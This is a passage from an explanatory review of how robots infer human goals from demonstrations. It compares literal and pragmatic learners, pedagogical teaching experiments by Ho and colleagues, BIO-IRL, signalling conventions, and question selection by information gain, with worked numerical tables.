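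| Teaching a robot that expects that | 12.5% | 89% |

The belief slowly approaches 100%, but the first round of teaching makes the biggest difference. Wang and colleagues show that models of this kind repeat a standard procedure, Sinkhorn scaling, which rescales the rows and then the columns of a table repeatedly until the values settle. Stopping early can cause errors. In a variant of the apple example, where the speaker names a number of red apples, a model that stopped after one round communicated the right number half the time on average, while a model that ran the full procedure always did.

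Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who ignores it, and that a pragmatic robot does at least as well with that teacher as a literal robot does. However, a pragmatic robot assumes the person is teaching, and it can do worse than a literal one when they aren't.

### How waiting becomes a signal

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built this kind of reasoning into an assistance game. Their simulated person doesn't care about teaching for its own sake, and only wants the right meal. The probability that the person takes action a^H is proportional to

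exp(βQ(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ)),

where s is the state of the kitchen, b is the robot's current belief about the recipe, a^R is the robot's action and θ is the recipe the person wants. Q is the best result that the pair can expect after these actions, and β measures how reliable the person is. Because Q depends on b, an action that corrects the robot's belief is worth more to the person than one that leaves it confused. The robot uses the same formula to interpret the action, multiplying its belief in each recipe by the probability of that action under that recipe.

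An action's value and the robot's interpretation of it depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last move, and at each move they look for values and interpretations that are consistent.

In their example, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes the person wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread. The salad also needs chopped spinach, while the soup needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach. Either player can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast.

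On the second turn, the person waits. The literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. Someone who wanted salad could then leave the spinach to the robot, so waiting isn't evidence against salad, and the robot never works out that the person wants soup. The pragmatic robot expects a person who wanted salad to add the spinach, so it takes the missing spinach as a sign of soup, and the pair finishes the meal. The person does the same things in both cases, and only the robot's interpretation differs.

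Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would succeed with four possible recipes, when the robot initially considered them equally likely. They compared a literal robot paired with a person who ignored what it would infer against a pragmatic robot paired with a person who took its beliefs into account. To make β easier to picture, the second column gives the chance that the person would choose an action certain to ruin the meal over one certain to complete it, if these were the only options.

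| β | Chance of the ruinous choice | Success with standard IRL | Success with teaching and a pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 8% | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 46% | 97% |
| Fully rational | 0% | 71% | 100% |

A person with β = 1 makes so many mistakes that the pragmatic robot can infer little from an unhelpful action. With β = 2.5, the teaching pair already does about as well as the standard pair does with a person who never makes a mistake.

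These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the robot's interpretation, because the person's behaviour changed too. In the soup example, interpretation alone decided the outcome, but that is a single case. In all of these simulations, the pragmatic robot had an exact model of how the person chose.

### A robot that nobody can correct

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, the person places one of the last two blocks and the robot then places the other. Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, and the robot assigns probability b to this shape and 1 − b to the shape with one block on top.

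The person puts a block at the side. This is the only right move for the shape they want, so a perfect builder would make it with probability 1. For the other shape, either position is right, so the robot expects a block at the side half the time. By Bayes' rule, its new belief in the shape the person wants is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is the highest belief that a literal robot can reach in one move, however rational it thinks the person is, so a starting belief of 20% rises only to 33%. More generally, if k moves are equally good for the shape the person wants and m moves, including those k, are equally good for the other one, a starting belief b can rise to at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). When both shapes allow the same moves, k equals m and this limit is b, so the robot learns nothing.

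The robot will put its block at the side only if its belief passes 50%, which requires a starting belief above one third. If its starting belief is lower, the person can't get the right shape whatever they do. If they put their block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want one there and completes that shape by adding a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot *incorrigible*, because no available action would correct it.

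A pragmatic robot avoids this by expecting a teacher who wants a block on top to place that one first. If the literal robot never made mistakes, the teacher could start with either block and the robot would supply the other, so a pragmatic robot could learn nothing from the order. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore have the teacher imagine a literal robot that is only noisily rational. In their main calculations, with a starting belief of 20%, this robot would wrongly add another block at the side 34% of the time after seeing one placed there, but would wrongly add another on top only 12% of the time after seeing one placed on top. This makes it safer for someone who wants a block on top to start with that one.

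Someone who wants both blocks at the side should place the first one there, because that is their only chance of getting the shape from a literal robot. A fully rational teacher's first block therefore reveals which shape they want, and the pragmatic robot becomes certain after one move, even if it initially gave that shape a probability of 1%.

This certainty depends on the teacher never making a mistake. The paper's formulas give the following results for less reliable teachers, assuming a starting belief of 20% and a score of 1 point for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

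| Teacher's reliability (β) | Pragmatic robot's belief after a block at the side | Where the robot puts its block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | On top (wrong) |
| 5 | 71% | At the side (right) |
| 10 | 95% | At the side (right) |
| Fully rational | 100% | At the side (right) |

A very unreliable teacher leaves the pragmatic robot no better off than the literal one.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

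Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the four-step chain gives the best possible pair of policies when the players are fully rational and every goal has a distinctive action that loses them nothing. A fully rational teacher takes an action that would not be best for any other goal, so the robot becomes certain of the goal at once. The pair has lost nothing by then, and can go on to act as if both had always known the goal. No pair of policies can do better than that, so these policies are optimal. The researchers' algorithm checks each goal in turn and reports failure if two goals share a best action or if signalling would involve a loss.

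A person can have a distinctive action for every goal only if they have at least as many actions as there are possible goals. That is possible when choosing between two shapes, but someone building one of the more than 10^400 houses in Laidlaw and colleagues' game has far too few actions. In such games, a single action would narrow down the goals without settling on one, and the researchers leave that case to future work. Their test was also small. It compared the literal and pragmatic robots in a simulation of the two-shape game, without human participants, over a range of starting beliefs and levels of human reliability.

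### Looking for rewards that explain the lesson

Brown and Niekum approach the problem from the robot's side, without a game. Ordinary Bayesian IRL asks how likely each recorded action would be under a candidate reward. Their method, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), also asks whether a good teacher with that reward would have chosen these demonstrations. For demonstrations D and a candidate reward R, it uses

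P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) × the product of P((s,a) | R) over every recorded pair.

To find the gap, the robot computes the lesson that SCOT, the set-cover teaching algorithm, would give for R with the same number of demonstrations. It measures how closely the inequalities from that lesson match the full set for R, does the same for the real demonstrations, and takes the difference. A large gap means that a teacher with reward R would have chosen different demonstrations.

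λ says how confident the robot is that the person is teaching well. At λ = 0, the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL. With a gap of 0.1, a λ of 1 reduces the likelihood of a reward by only 10%, a λ of 10 reduces it by 63%, and a λ of 100 practically rules the reward out. A designer can therefore place the robot anywhere between literal and pragmatic, though someone still has to choose the number.

Brown and Niekum illustrate BIO-IRL with a row of orange, white and black states and a single demonstration that several policies could explain. Bayesian IRL gives them all the same likelihood. BIO-IRL also takes into account that a teacher who preferred black to both other colours would have started at the far left and gone all the way to the right. This teacher didn't, so BIO-IRL favours a reward under which orange and black are equally good and both better than white.

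Because the method evaluates the lesson as a whole, it also treats repetition differently from Bayesian IRL, which counts every recorded step as separate evidence, as if the demonstrations were random samples of the person's behaviour. Teachers don't normally show the same thing twice, so their choice of what to include is also evidence.

The researchers tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task in which balls start at various places on a table and must go into one of four corner bins. The person may prefer some bins to others, so the best bin for a ball depends on both those preferences and how far away each bin is. Over 50 random sets of preferences, BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than Bayesian IRL to learn equally good behaviour. But this was the most favourable test possible, because SCOT chose all the demonstrations and BIO-IRL assumes a teacher who uses SCOT. Cakmak and Lopes found that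 only 5 of 40 people gave an optimal lesson without advice, so a robot with a high λ might often rule out the true reward because its owner taught it badly.

BIO-IRL also takes more computation, since the robot has to design a lesson for every reward it considers. The step that takes the most computation is finding the best policy for each reward, but Bayesian IRL has to do this too, and the robot can reuse results when two rewards lead to the same policy.

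### Artificial teachers with 35 goals

All of these robots reason explicitly about a teacher. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gets a similar effect by instead changing what the teacher and the learner practise. Suppose a red and a green block are close together, a blue one is further away, and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". Moving the blue block to the other two would achieve this, but it could also mean "blue next to red". Moving the green block to the blue one avoids this ambiguity.

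The researchers used two simulated robot arms, a teacher and a learner, with three blocks and 35 goals, including stacks and pyramids. They trained a naive teacher to reach every goal. A second, pedagogical teacher had the same training but earned an extra reward whenever it correctly inferred its own goal from the movement it had just made. They then tried 500 situations in which one arrangement of the blocks could satisfy two goals. The naive teacher's demonstrations for the two goals achieved the same things 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher.

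The learner guesses the goal of each demonstration by estimating how likely it would be to make the same moves if it were pursuing each possible goal. The teacher tells it whether the guess is right, and the learner then practises. A pragmatic learner also gets an extra reward when it can infer its own goals from its movements. The table gives the share of goals that the learner inferred correctly multiplied by the share that it could reach, which is roughly its chance of understanding a demonstration and then reaching the goal shown.

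| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 per goal | 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 15% | 62% | 70% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 31% | 72% | 76% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 52% | 73% | 73% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 62% | 80% | 82% |

The pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner did as well with 100 demonstrations per goal as the naive teacher and literal learner did with 500. With 1,000 per goal, the advantage was much smaller, because plenty of examples can make up for ambiguous ones. With fewer than 100 per goal, none of the pairs mastered all the goals. Even 100 for each of the 35 goals is 3,500 demonstrations, far more than anyone would give a robot at home.

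Most of the gain at 100 demonstrations came from the pragmatic learner, even when its teacher was naive. The learner had practised moving in a different way for each goal, which probably made it better at telling the goals apart in anyone's movements. With a naive teacher, the gain can't have come from correctly recognising a lesson, because that teacher wasn't choosing its movements to be clear. Neither the learner nor the teacher had a model of the other. So the experiment is good evidence that clearer demonstrations and better goal inference reduce the number of examples needed, but weaker evidence about the value of knowing that the other side is teaching.

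### When the two sides choose different conventions

A pragmatic robot's interpretation is right only if the person has the same one in mind, and sometimes several would work equally well. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for the blue object seems natural, but if the person expects the robot to respond to the blue button by bringing the red object, they should press blue when they want red, and the robot should bring red. Both conventions are equilibria. If the person uses one and the robot the other, the robot brings the wrong object every time, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

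People often solve such problems by picking the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*. For example, two people who have to meet but haven't agreed on a time might both choose noon. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to predict such choices. In the block game, the focal point is how a person would do the task without thinking about the robot. Both players can work out what that person would do and reason upwards from there, so they arrive at the same convention without discussing it. This works only if they imagine the same person and the same starting belief. It also doesn't help with two unmarked buttons, because someone who ignored the robot would have no reason to press either one.

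Even players with almost the same starting point can end up with completely different conventions. Wang and colleagues give a mathematical example, which we can picture as a person using three gestures to ask for three dishes. Each number in the example measures how well a gesture fits a dish.

| | Soup | Salad | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wave | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Nod | 0 | 0 | 1 |

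A nod can only mean sandwich, so if each gesture has its own meaning, a wave must mean salad and pointing must mean soup. If the robot's table is the same except for one small error, a 0.1 instead of a 0 for a nod meaning soup, a second convention becomes possible, in which pointing means salad, a wave means sandwich and a nod means soup. The model compares conventions by multiplying the three numbers each one uses. The person's convention scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the new one scores 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, so a robot that always picks the highest-scoring convention will misunderstand every gesture.

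A robot does better if it weighs the two conventions by how well they fit instead of choosing one outright. It then gets the dish right 41% of the time, slightly better than guessing. As it gives more weight to the better-scoring convention, its success falls to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, short of that extreme, small enough differences between the two sides' starting points cause only small differences in how they use and read signals. In their simulations, reasoning to the end of the chain was also less sensitive to such differences than stopping after one round.

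They class Fisac and colleagues' robot among the models that stop after one round and then pick the single best action, a design they consider more fragile. That seems slightly unfair, since Fisac and colleagues look for values and interpretations that agree at every move, and their robot keeps a probability for every recipe. But the robot does choose the single best action for its current beliefs, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have more than one solution.

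## How people teach, and what happens when a robot assumes it

A pragmatic robot relies on people changing their behaviour when they teach, in roughly the way its model predicts. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two online experiments, with sixty people in each, that tested whether people do this. One group only had to do a task, while the other also had to show a partner something about it.

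### Taking the clearer route

The first experiment used a small grid with three possible goals, and participants knew which one held the reward. The doing group earned a bonus for reaching it. The showing group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves, and the partner didn't know where the reward was.

The route a person takes to a goal is evidence of which goal they wanted, even after they arrive, because people sometimes reach the wrong goal by mistake. Suppose someone stands midway between goals X and Y. They can reach X by an outer route, which leads away from Y from the first step, or by an inner route, whose first step makes sense for either goal. To use invented numbers, someone who wants X takes each route 48% of the time. Someone who wants Y ends up at X by mistake 3% of the time along the inner route and 1% of the time along the outer one. If both goals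 were equally likely beforehand, an observer would be 98% sure the person wanted X after seeing the outer route and 94% sure after seeing the inner one. Ho and colleagues prove for a small grid of this kind that a teacher should favour the outer route.

People did much the same. For two of the three goals, the showing group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times in three attempts, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but the showing group also taught by zigzagging more, perhaps because a zigzag was the closest they could get to heading straight for the goal.

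### Showing which squares are safe

The second experiment is closer to learning a reward function. Participants crossed a grid to reach a yellow square worth 10 points. White squares had no penalty, but orange, purple and cyan squares could each be safe or dangerous, and participants lost 2 points each time they stepped on a dangerous one. These three colours gave eight possible reward functions, and participants played a round with each, knowing which colours were safe. The showing group also knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their bonus.

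The doing group mostly took efficient routes. The showing group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured squares when they could have used white ones, and stepped back and forth between safe colours.

| Average in the second experiment | Doing group | Showing group |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to squares already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of squares that were coloured, after the first coloured one | 82% | 87% |
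| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Stepping back and forth makes sense as a message to an observer who expects some mistakes, even though it looks pointless. Someone might step on a dangerous orange square once by accident, but they probably wouldn't do it four times in a row.

The two groups scored about the same number of points, so teaching didn't make people worse at the task. However, the game made it easy to teach without losing points, because it had no penalty for extra steps over safe squares. Some participants took more than 25 steps.

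Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded routes to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that looks for the reward weights that make the recorded moves most probable. It assumes that the person is simply doing the task. Overall, the algorithm got closer to the true weights with the showing group's routes than with the doing group's. This is some of the most direct evidence that a robot can learn more from being taught than from watching, since real people produced both sets of routes and the robot didn't have to recognise that it was being taught. But the comparison used similar numbers of routes from each group, so we can't tell from this result how many ordinary routes it would take to match the instructive ones.

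### Paying to be understood

People will also give up points to teach. In a later experiment in *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red square, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green squares could move the player two squares forward instead of one. These jumps worked three times out of four in some rounds and one time out of four in others. All 80 participants knew which kind of round they were in. The 41 people in the showing group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could work out the kind of round from their moves.

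The showing group made an average of 0.71 more jumps per round, and the odds that a jump risked landing on a red square were about 2.7 times as high. A risky jump can be a good lesson even when it fails, because someone who tries to leap over a red square presumably expects to clear it, which suggests that the green squares are strong. Only an observer who asks what the person was trying to do can learn this from a failed jump. The researchers also simulated a teacher who assumed that observers would only count how often jumps succeeded. That teacher jumped more than someone doing the task, but didn't take more risks, so it couldn't explain what the participants did.

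The lesson here was about how the world works rather than what anyone wants. Still, a robot that assumes people always do what is best for the task would misread such behaviour, because a good teacher may deliberately do something that a good player would avoid.

A similar problem arises with praise. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review experiments in which people trained simulated learners with rewards and punishments. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but the people used rewards to tell the learner it was heading in the right direction. In one study, they gave a beginner a high reward for a fairly good move and an expert a low or negative reward for the same move. The researchers who ran that study then designed an algorithm that treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action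 was better than the learner's usual behaviour.

### How human learners read a lesson

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, tested whether people learn more from a demonstration when they know it is meant to teach. They showed each of the 464 routes from the coloured-squares experiment to four new people. They told two of the four that the player knew someone was watching and was trying to show which colours were safe. Each viewer saw one route, then judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous, winning or losing 5 cents per answer.

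Routes from the showing group multiplied viewers' odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while telling viewers that the player was teaching multiplied them by only 1.14. A viewer who would otherwise have been right 75% of the time would be right 82% of the time with the first change and 77% with the second. So most of the benefit came from what the teacher did rather than from the learner knowing about it.

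Half of the viewers who expected a lesson were watching someone who was only doing the task. If mistakenly expecting a lesson were harmful, these viewers should have done worse than those who expected nothing in particular. There was no sign of this, since the small benefit of expecting a lesson didn't differ significantly between teaching routes and ordinary ones. People may have treated what the researchers told them as a hint and given it less weight when the route looked ordinary.

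In the jumping experiment, 320 viewers judged whether the green squares were strong or weak. The showing group's moves were again better lessons, more than doubling the odds of a correct answer. But telling viewers to expect a lesson made no difference. The researchers suggest that there was little room for improvement because viewers chose between only two possibilities instead of eight.

The learner's interpretation can also matter a lot. The 2020 paper discusses an experiment by Ildikó Király and colleagues in which infants watched an adult use their head to switch on a light. The adult's hands were either free or holding a blanket. When the adult had first called the infant's name and caught their eye, infants copied the method more often if the adult's hands had been free. When the adult hadn't done this, the researchers found no such difference. An adult who is teaching and could easily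 have used a hand presumably has a reason for using their head.

### Four pairings of person and robot

A person may or may not be teaching, and a robot may or may not assume that they are. Milli and Dragan compare the four combinations in any game where the person and the robot share a reward. They write U(H, R) for the average score of person H with robot R, and define the players one after another:

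- H₀ is a person who simply does the task.
- R₀ is the literal robot, which responds to H₀ as well as possible.
- H₁ is a teacher, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- R₁ is the pragmatic robot, which responds to H₁ as well as possible.

The proof has three lines:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because no robot does better with a teacher than R₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as the person who ignores it.
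3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because no robot does better with a person who isn't teaching than R₀.

Together, these results rank the four pairings. A pragmatic robot that assumes a person is teaching when they aren't comes last, or at best ties for last.

The theorem holds even if the teacher is clumsy or irrational, as long as their teaching doesn't make things worse. However, it relies on the strong assumption that each robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects. It also gives only the order of the four scores, not the distances between them, so a designer can't use it to decide which robot to build.

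### Certain of a falsehood

Milli and Dragan's grass example shows how the worst pairing goes wrong. The pragmatic robot expects people to cross the grass whenever they are allowed to. Suppose crossing is allowed, but the person is just walking somewhere, not teaching the robot. Half the time, the person happens to take the pavement, and the robot becomes certain that the grass is off limits.

If the person crosses the grass the next day, this robot can't explain it, because it was certain that nobody would take the pavement if the grass was fine or cross the grass if it wasn't. A designer could fix this by assuming that teachers slip up 1% of the time. Each pavement walk would then multiply the odds that the grass is off limits by 99, and each walk across the grass would divide them by 99. But if someone took each route half the time, the robot would keep switching between being nearly certain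 that the grass is off limits and nearly certain that it's fine. A literal robot with the same allowance for slips would soon learn that the grass is fine, because it would treat a walk across the grass as strong evidence that it's fine and a pavement walk as only weak evidence that it isn't.

The literal robot makes a milder mistake with a teacher. If the grass is off limits, one walk on the pavement leaves the robot only 67% sure of this, when it could have been certain. It favors the right answer too weakly, but more walks will strengthen its belief.

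Suppose that after one walk the robot can either act on its belief or ask the person about the grass. Asking loses 2 points and a wrong guess loses 10. Before the walk, the grass is equally likely to be allowed or off limits. The literal robot asks whenever it sees a pavement walk, because a guess would be wrong a third of the time, while the pragmatic robot never asks.

| Person | Robot | Average loss |
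|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 0 points |
| Teaching | Literal | 1 point |
| Just walking | Literal | 1.5 points |
| Just walking | Pragmatic | 2.5 points |

The order matches the theorem, but the best choice of robot depends on how many people teach. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot loses less on average if more than half of them do. If a wrong guess loses 20 points instead of 10, that threshold rises to 78%. A designer who doesn't know how common teaching is, and whose robot could do serious damage by being wrong, therefore has a good reason to prefer the literal robot.

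### The same robots with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes from Ho and colleagues' coloured-squares experiment. Their pragmatic robot used a model of teaching from the 2018 paper, in which a person who knows the true reward function r acts as if each move earned

r′ = r + κ × (the increase in a literal robot's belief in r).

The first term is the ordinary reward for the move. κ measures how much the person cares about being understood; if it is zero, they are just doing the task. The researchers used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to produce the most human-like routes. Each robot saw a route and picked the most probable of the eight reward functions.

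As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the doing group than the literal robot did with the showing group. But with the showing group, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the literal robot is better with teachers. Still, assuming that people were teaching brought the pragmatic robot no detectable benefit, even though these people had been asked to teach and had money at stake.

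When the researchers replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate, as expected. The problem must therefore come from how real teachers differ from the model.

Perhaps some people in the showing group weren't really teaching. The ordinary model of doing a task fit 89.7% of the doing group better, but the teaching model fit only 70% of the showing group better. Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people followed the teaching model and the rest just did the task. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

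Another model assumes that each person switches between teaching and doing from one move to the next. The best single setting for the whole group was an even split, but many individuals were close to always teaching or always doing. If everyone had followed the even split, the pragmatic robot would have been right 97% of the time. With each person's own best setting, the figure was again 90%.

This explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot should have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified. The zigzags in the first experiment are the kind of departure the model might be missing. A person who teaches in an unexpected way still tends to avoid dangerous squares, and the literal robot can learn from that. The pragmatic robot also draws conclusions from what a good teacher would have done differently,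 and these conclusions are wrong if the person has a different idea of how to teach.

The human viewers in the 2018 study saw the same routes and did slightly better when they expected a lesson, so it was possible to benefit from knowing the routes were meant to teach. The pragmatic robot may have relied too heavily on one precise account of how people teach.

### Why a better model of people can mislead

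Milli and Dragan tried to fix the pragmatic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, but the robot's accuracy didn't improve. The new model was a mixture of teaching and doing, and it predicted the showing group's moves much better than either pure model.

They explain this by distinguishing two ways to score a model. *Predictive likelihood* is the probability the model gives to people's actions, given their goals. *Inferential likelihood* is the probability it gives to people's true goals, given only their actions. A robot needs a model with high inferential likelihood, but designers usually fit models for predictive likelihood.

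Their proof uses an abstract example, which we can picture as a person making either soup or salad. In nine recorded meals, the person fetched a pot twice and tomatoes once when making soup, and tomatoes twice and spinach four times when making salad. Two models are the same for soup but differ for salad.

| | Pot | Tomatoes | Spinach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Salad, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
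| Salad, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the recorded frequencies exactly, and gives the nine actions four times the probability that model B does. But a pot always means soup and spinach always means salad under either model, so model B's mistake about how often people fetch spinach does no harm. Only the tomatoes leave any doubt. If the robot initially considers the two dishes equally likely, model A leaves it at 50% for each after it sees tomatoes. Model B makes it 67% sure of salad, which was the right answer two times out of three. Over all nine meals, model A gives the true dishes a probability of 1/8, or 0.125, and model B gives them 4/27, or about 0.148. (The paper's own figure for model B contains an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result, but the claim is correct.)

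The example depends on a second error, the robot's assumption that the dishes were equally common, when six of the nine people were making salad. If the robot had known the true proportions, it would have inferred the dishes better with model A. Model B does better only because its error about salad happens to offset the robot's error about how common salad is. So accurate models of behaviour aren't harmful in themselves. If both the model and the starting beliefs were exactly right, no other way of assigning probabilities to the goals would do better on average.

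Real models are never exactly right, though, and it matters where they are wrong. A model could predict someone's route much better by learning that they like to walk along walls, but if they do so in every round, this habit doesn't help the robot work out which colours are safe. A small error in the model's estimate of how often teachers avoid a safe colour would hardly affect its predictions, but could reverse the robot's conclusion. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for inference, although this is harder to compute because the score for each goal depends on all the others.

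A robot might also try to work out whether it is being taught. In their 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that estimated from a person's moves how likely they were to be teaching. On average, the estimated probability was about 9 percentage points higher for the showing group than for the doing group in the coloured-squares task, and 17 points higher in the jumping task. So behaviour contains clues about whether someone is teaching, but these differences are too small for a robot to be confident about any one person.

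### Accuracy or control

In their 2026 paper, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds. They argue that it responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of people is accurate. This gives the person more control over the result and avoids the overconfidence of a literal robot that nobody can correct.

Their game with two blocks left to place shows what this means, and also what it leaves out. Suppose that 20% of people want both blocks at the side and 80% want one at the side and one on top, and that the robot knows this. At these odds, the literal robot always completes the more common shape, while the pragmatic robot takes a first block at the side as a request for another. But someone who is just building, and who wants a block on top, starts at the side half the time. If nobody makes mistakes, the pairs build the right shape this often:

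| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 80% | 100% |
| Just building | 80% | 60% |

The theorem and the reply both hold in this game. With someone who is just building, the pragmatic robot makes twice as many mistakes as the literal one. But a fifth of people can never get what they want from the literal robot, while anyone can get either shape from the pragmatic robot once they know which block to place first.

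As in the grass example, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of people teach. But this threshold depends on how rare the unusual request is. If only 1% of people want both blocks at the side, about 98% would have to teach for the pragmatic robot to do better. A designer might still choose it to serve that 1%, particularly if the wrong result would be much worse for them than for everyone else.

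"Whatever the model's accuracy" is therefore a claim about what people could make the robot do, and its practical value depends on whether they find out how. Someone who gets the wrong shape might try the other order next time, but with the literal robot, experimenting would not help a person who wants both blocks at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make this argument only briefly, and they haven't shown that real people would discover or remember the convention.

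### Evidence that would decide

The existing data can't settle this, because the people in Ho and colleagues' experiments never saw how a robot responded. They made their routes for an unseen human partner, and the robots processed the recordings afterwards. The people therefore had no chance to notice a misunderstanding and change their approach, and such changes should favour the pragmatic robot if Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right.

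A better test would have each person work with both robots for many rounds, in a task where people have to give something up to teach. Only some participants would know that the robot was learning from them. The researchers would fit the model of teaching to one group of people and test it on another, so that the test included habits the model hadn't been fitted to. They would also need to measure how often the pair got the right result, how this changed with practice, and how often the robot kept someone from getting what they wanted. If people quickly learned the pragmatic robot's conventions, its poor performance with beginners might be acceptable, but if they kept behaving as they would alone, the literal robot would be the better choice for most tasks.

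Malik and colleagues' cooking pilot came fairly close to this design, but it was very small, and many participants treated both robots much the same. Perhaps most home users never think about what the robot will infer.

Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on the human side instead, by building robots that are easy to teach. Ho and colleagues' results give this some support. The teacher's behaviour helped human viewers more than knowing they were being taught did, and a standard algorithm with no model of teaching learned more from the showing group. Cakmak and Lopes also found that a few sentences of advice improved people's teaching. A literal robot can benefit from better lessons without having to guess whether it is being taught.

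## Asking, correcting and telling

When a robot asks a question, it doesn't have to guess whether the person is teaching, because the answer is plainly meant for it. The same goes for an instruction such as "keep away from the laptop". Asking also spares the person from planning a lesson, which most of Cakmak and Lopes's volunteers did badly. The robot then has the hard task of deciding what to ask and what a short answer or a push on its arm implies about the person's other preferences.

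### How a robot picks a question

Suppose a robot thinks that a person's extra penalty for each step beside the laptop is equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 4 points. Every step also loses 1 point. The robot can ask whether the person would accept a longer route that avoids two steps beside the laptop. Using its model of noisily rational people, it works out how likely a yes is under each penalty, and what it would believe after each answer. The question's *information gain* is the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty, which equals

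H(answer) − the average of H(answer | penalty).

H measures unpredictability in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the robot now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the robot knew the penalty.

| Question | Yes if the penalty is 0.5 | Yes if it is 2 | Yes if it is 4 | Unpredictability of the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
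| Swap one route for an equally good one? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| Accept 2 extra steps? | 27% | 88% | 99.8% | 0.86 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Accept 6 extra steps? | 0.7% | 12% | 88% | 0.92 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Accept 20 extra steps? | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0 | about 0 |

The third question is the best of the four. A yes would raise the robot's belief in a penalty of 4 from 33% to 87%, and a no would cut it to 6%. After the answer, the robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, recalculates the table and asks again. If people never made mistakes and every limit were equally likely, this would amount to the halving method for finding someone's longest acceptable detour.

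The first question is a trap. Its answer is the hardest to predict, but only because the person would be tossing a coin.

Brown and Niekum compared three ways of choosing questions on 100 random 10-by-10 grids with ten features. In each round, the robot picked a cell, saw the best trip from there, and re-estimated the feature weights with Bayesian IRL.

- Max Entropy picks the cell where the robot is least able to predict the person's action.
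- Max Infogain picks the trip that the robot expects to change its beliefs most.
- Max VaR (value at risk) looks for the cell where the robot's best guess could be most costly. For each cell, it estimates a loss that the guess has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and it asks about the cell where this figure is highest.

The researchers also tried random questions and the lesson chosen by SCOT, the set-cover teaching algorithm. SCOT requires the right answers in advance, so no robot could use it to choose questions, but it shows roughly how well the best possible questions would work.

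All three strategies did about equally well at first, probably because a robot with no information yet can learn from almost any trip. Later, Max VaR came close to SCOT and Max Infogain also did well, but Max Entropy did no better than random. Max Entropy may waste questions on cells where the choice doesn't matter, because in Brown and Niekum's set-up a person with several equally good actions picks among them at random (see the first row of the table).

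A robot that asks good questions can learn almost as fast as one with an ideal teacher, at least on a small grid where every answer is correct. Real teachers are far from ideal, so such a robot might well learn faster than one that waits for its owner to plan a lesson. Brown and Niekum didn't test this with people.

People also get tired of questions. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The robot may not know how to pick up an unfamiliar food, but it asks for help only selectively, using a prediction of how much workload a question would add for the person being fed.

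### Choosing between two clips

Every question in the table is a comparison between two routes. The robot usually assumes the person's choices are noisily rational and looks for a reward function that makes the recorded choices likely.

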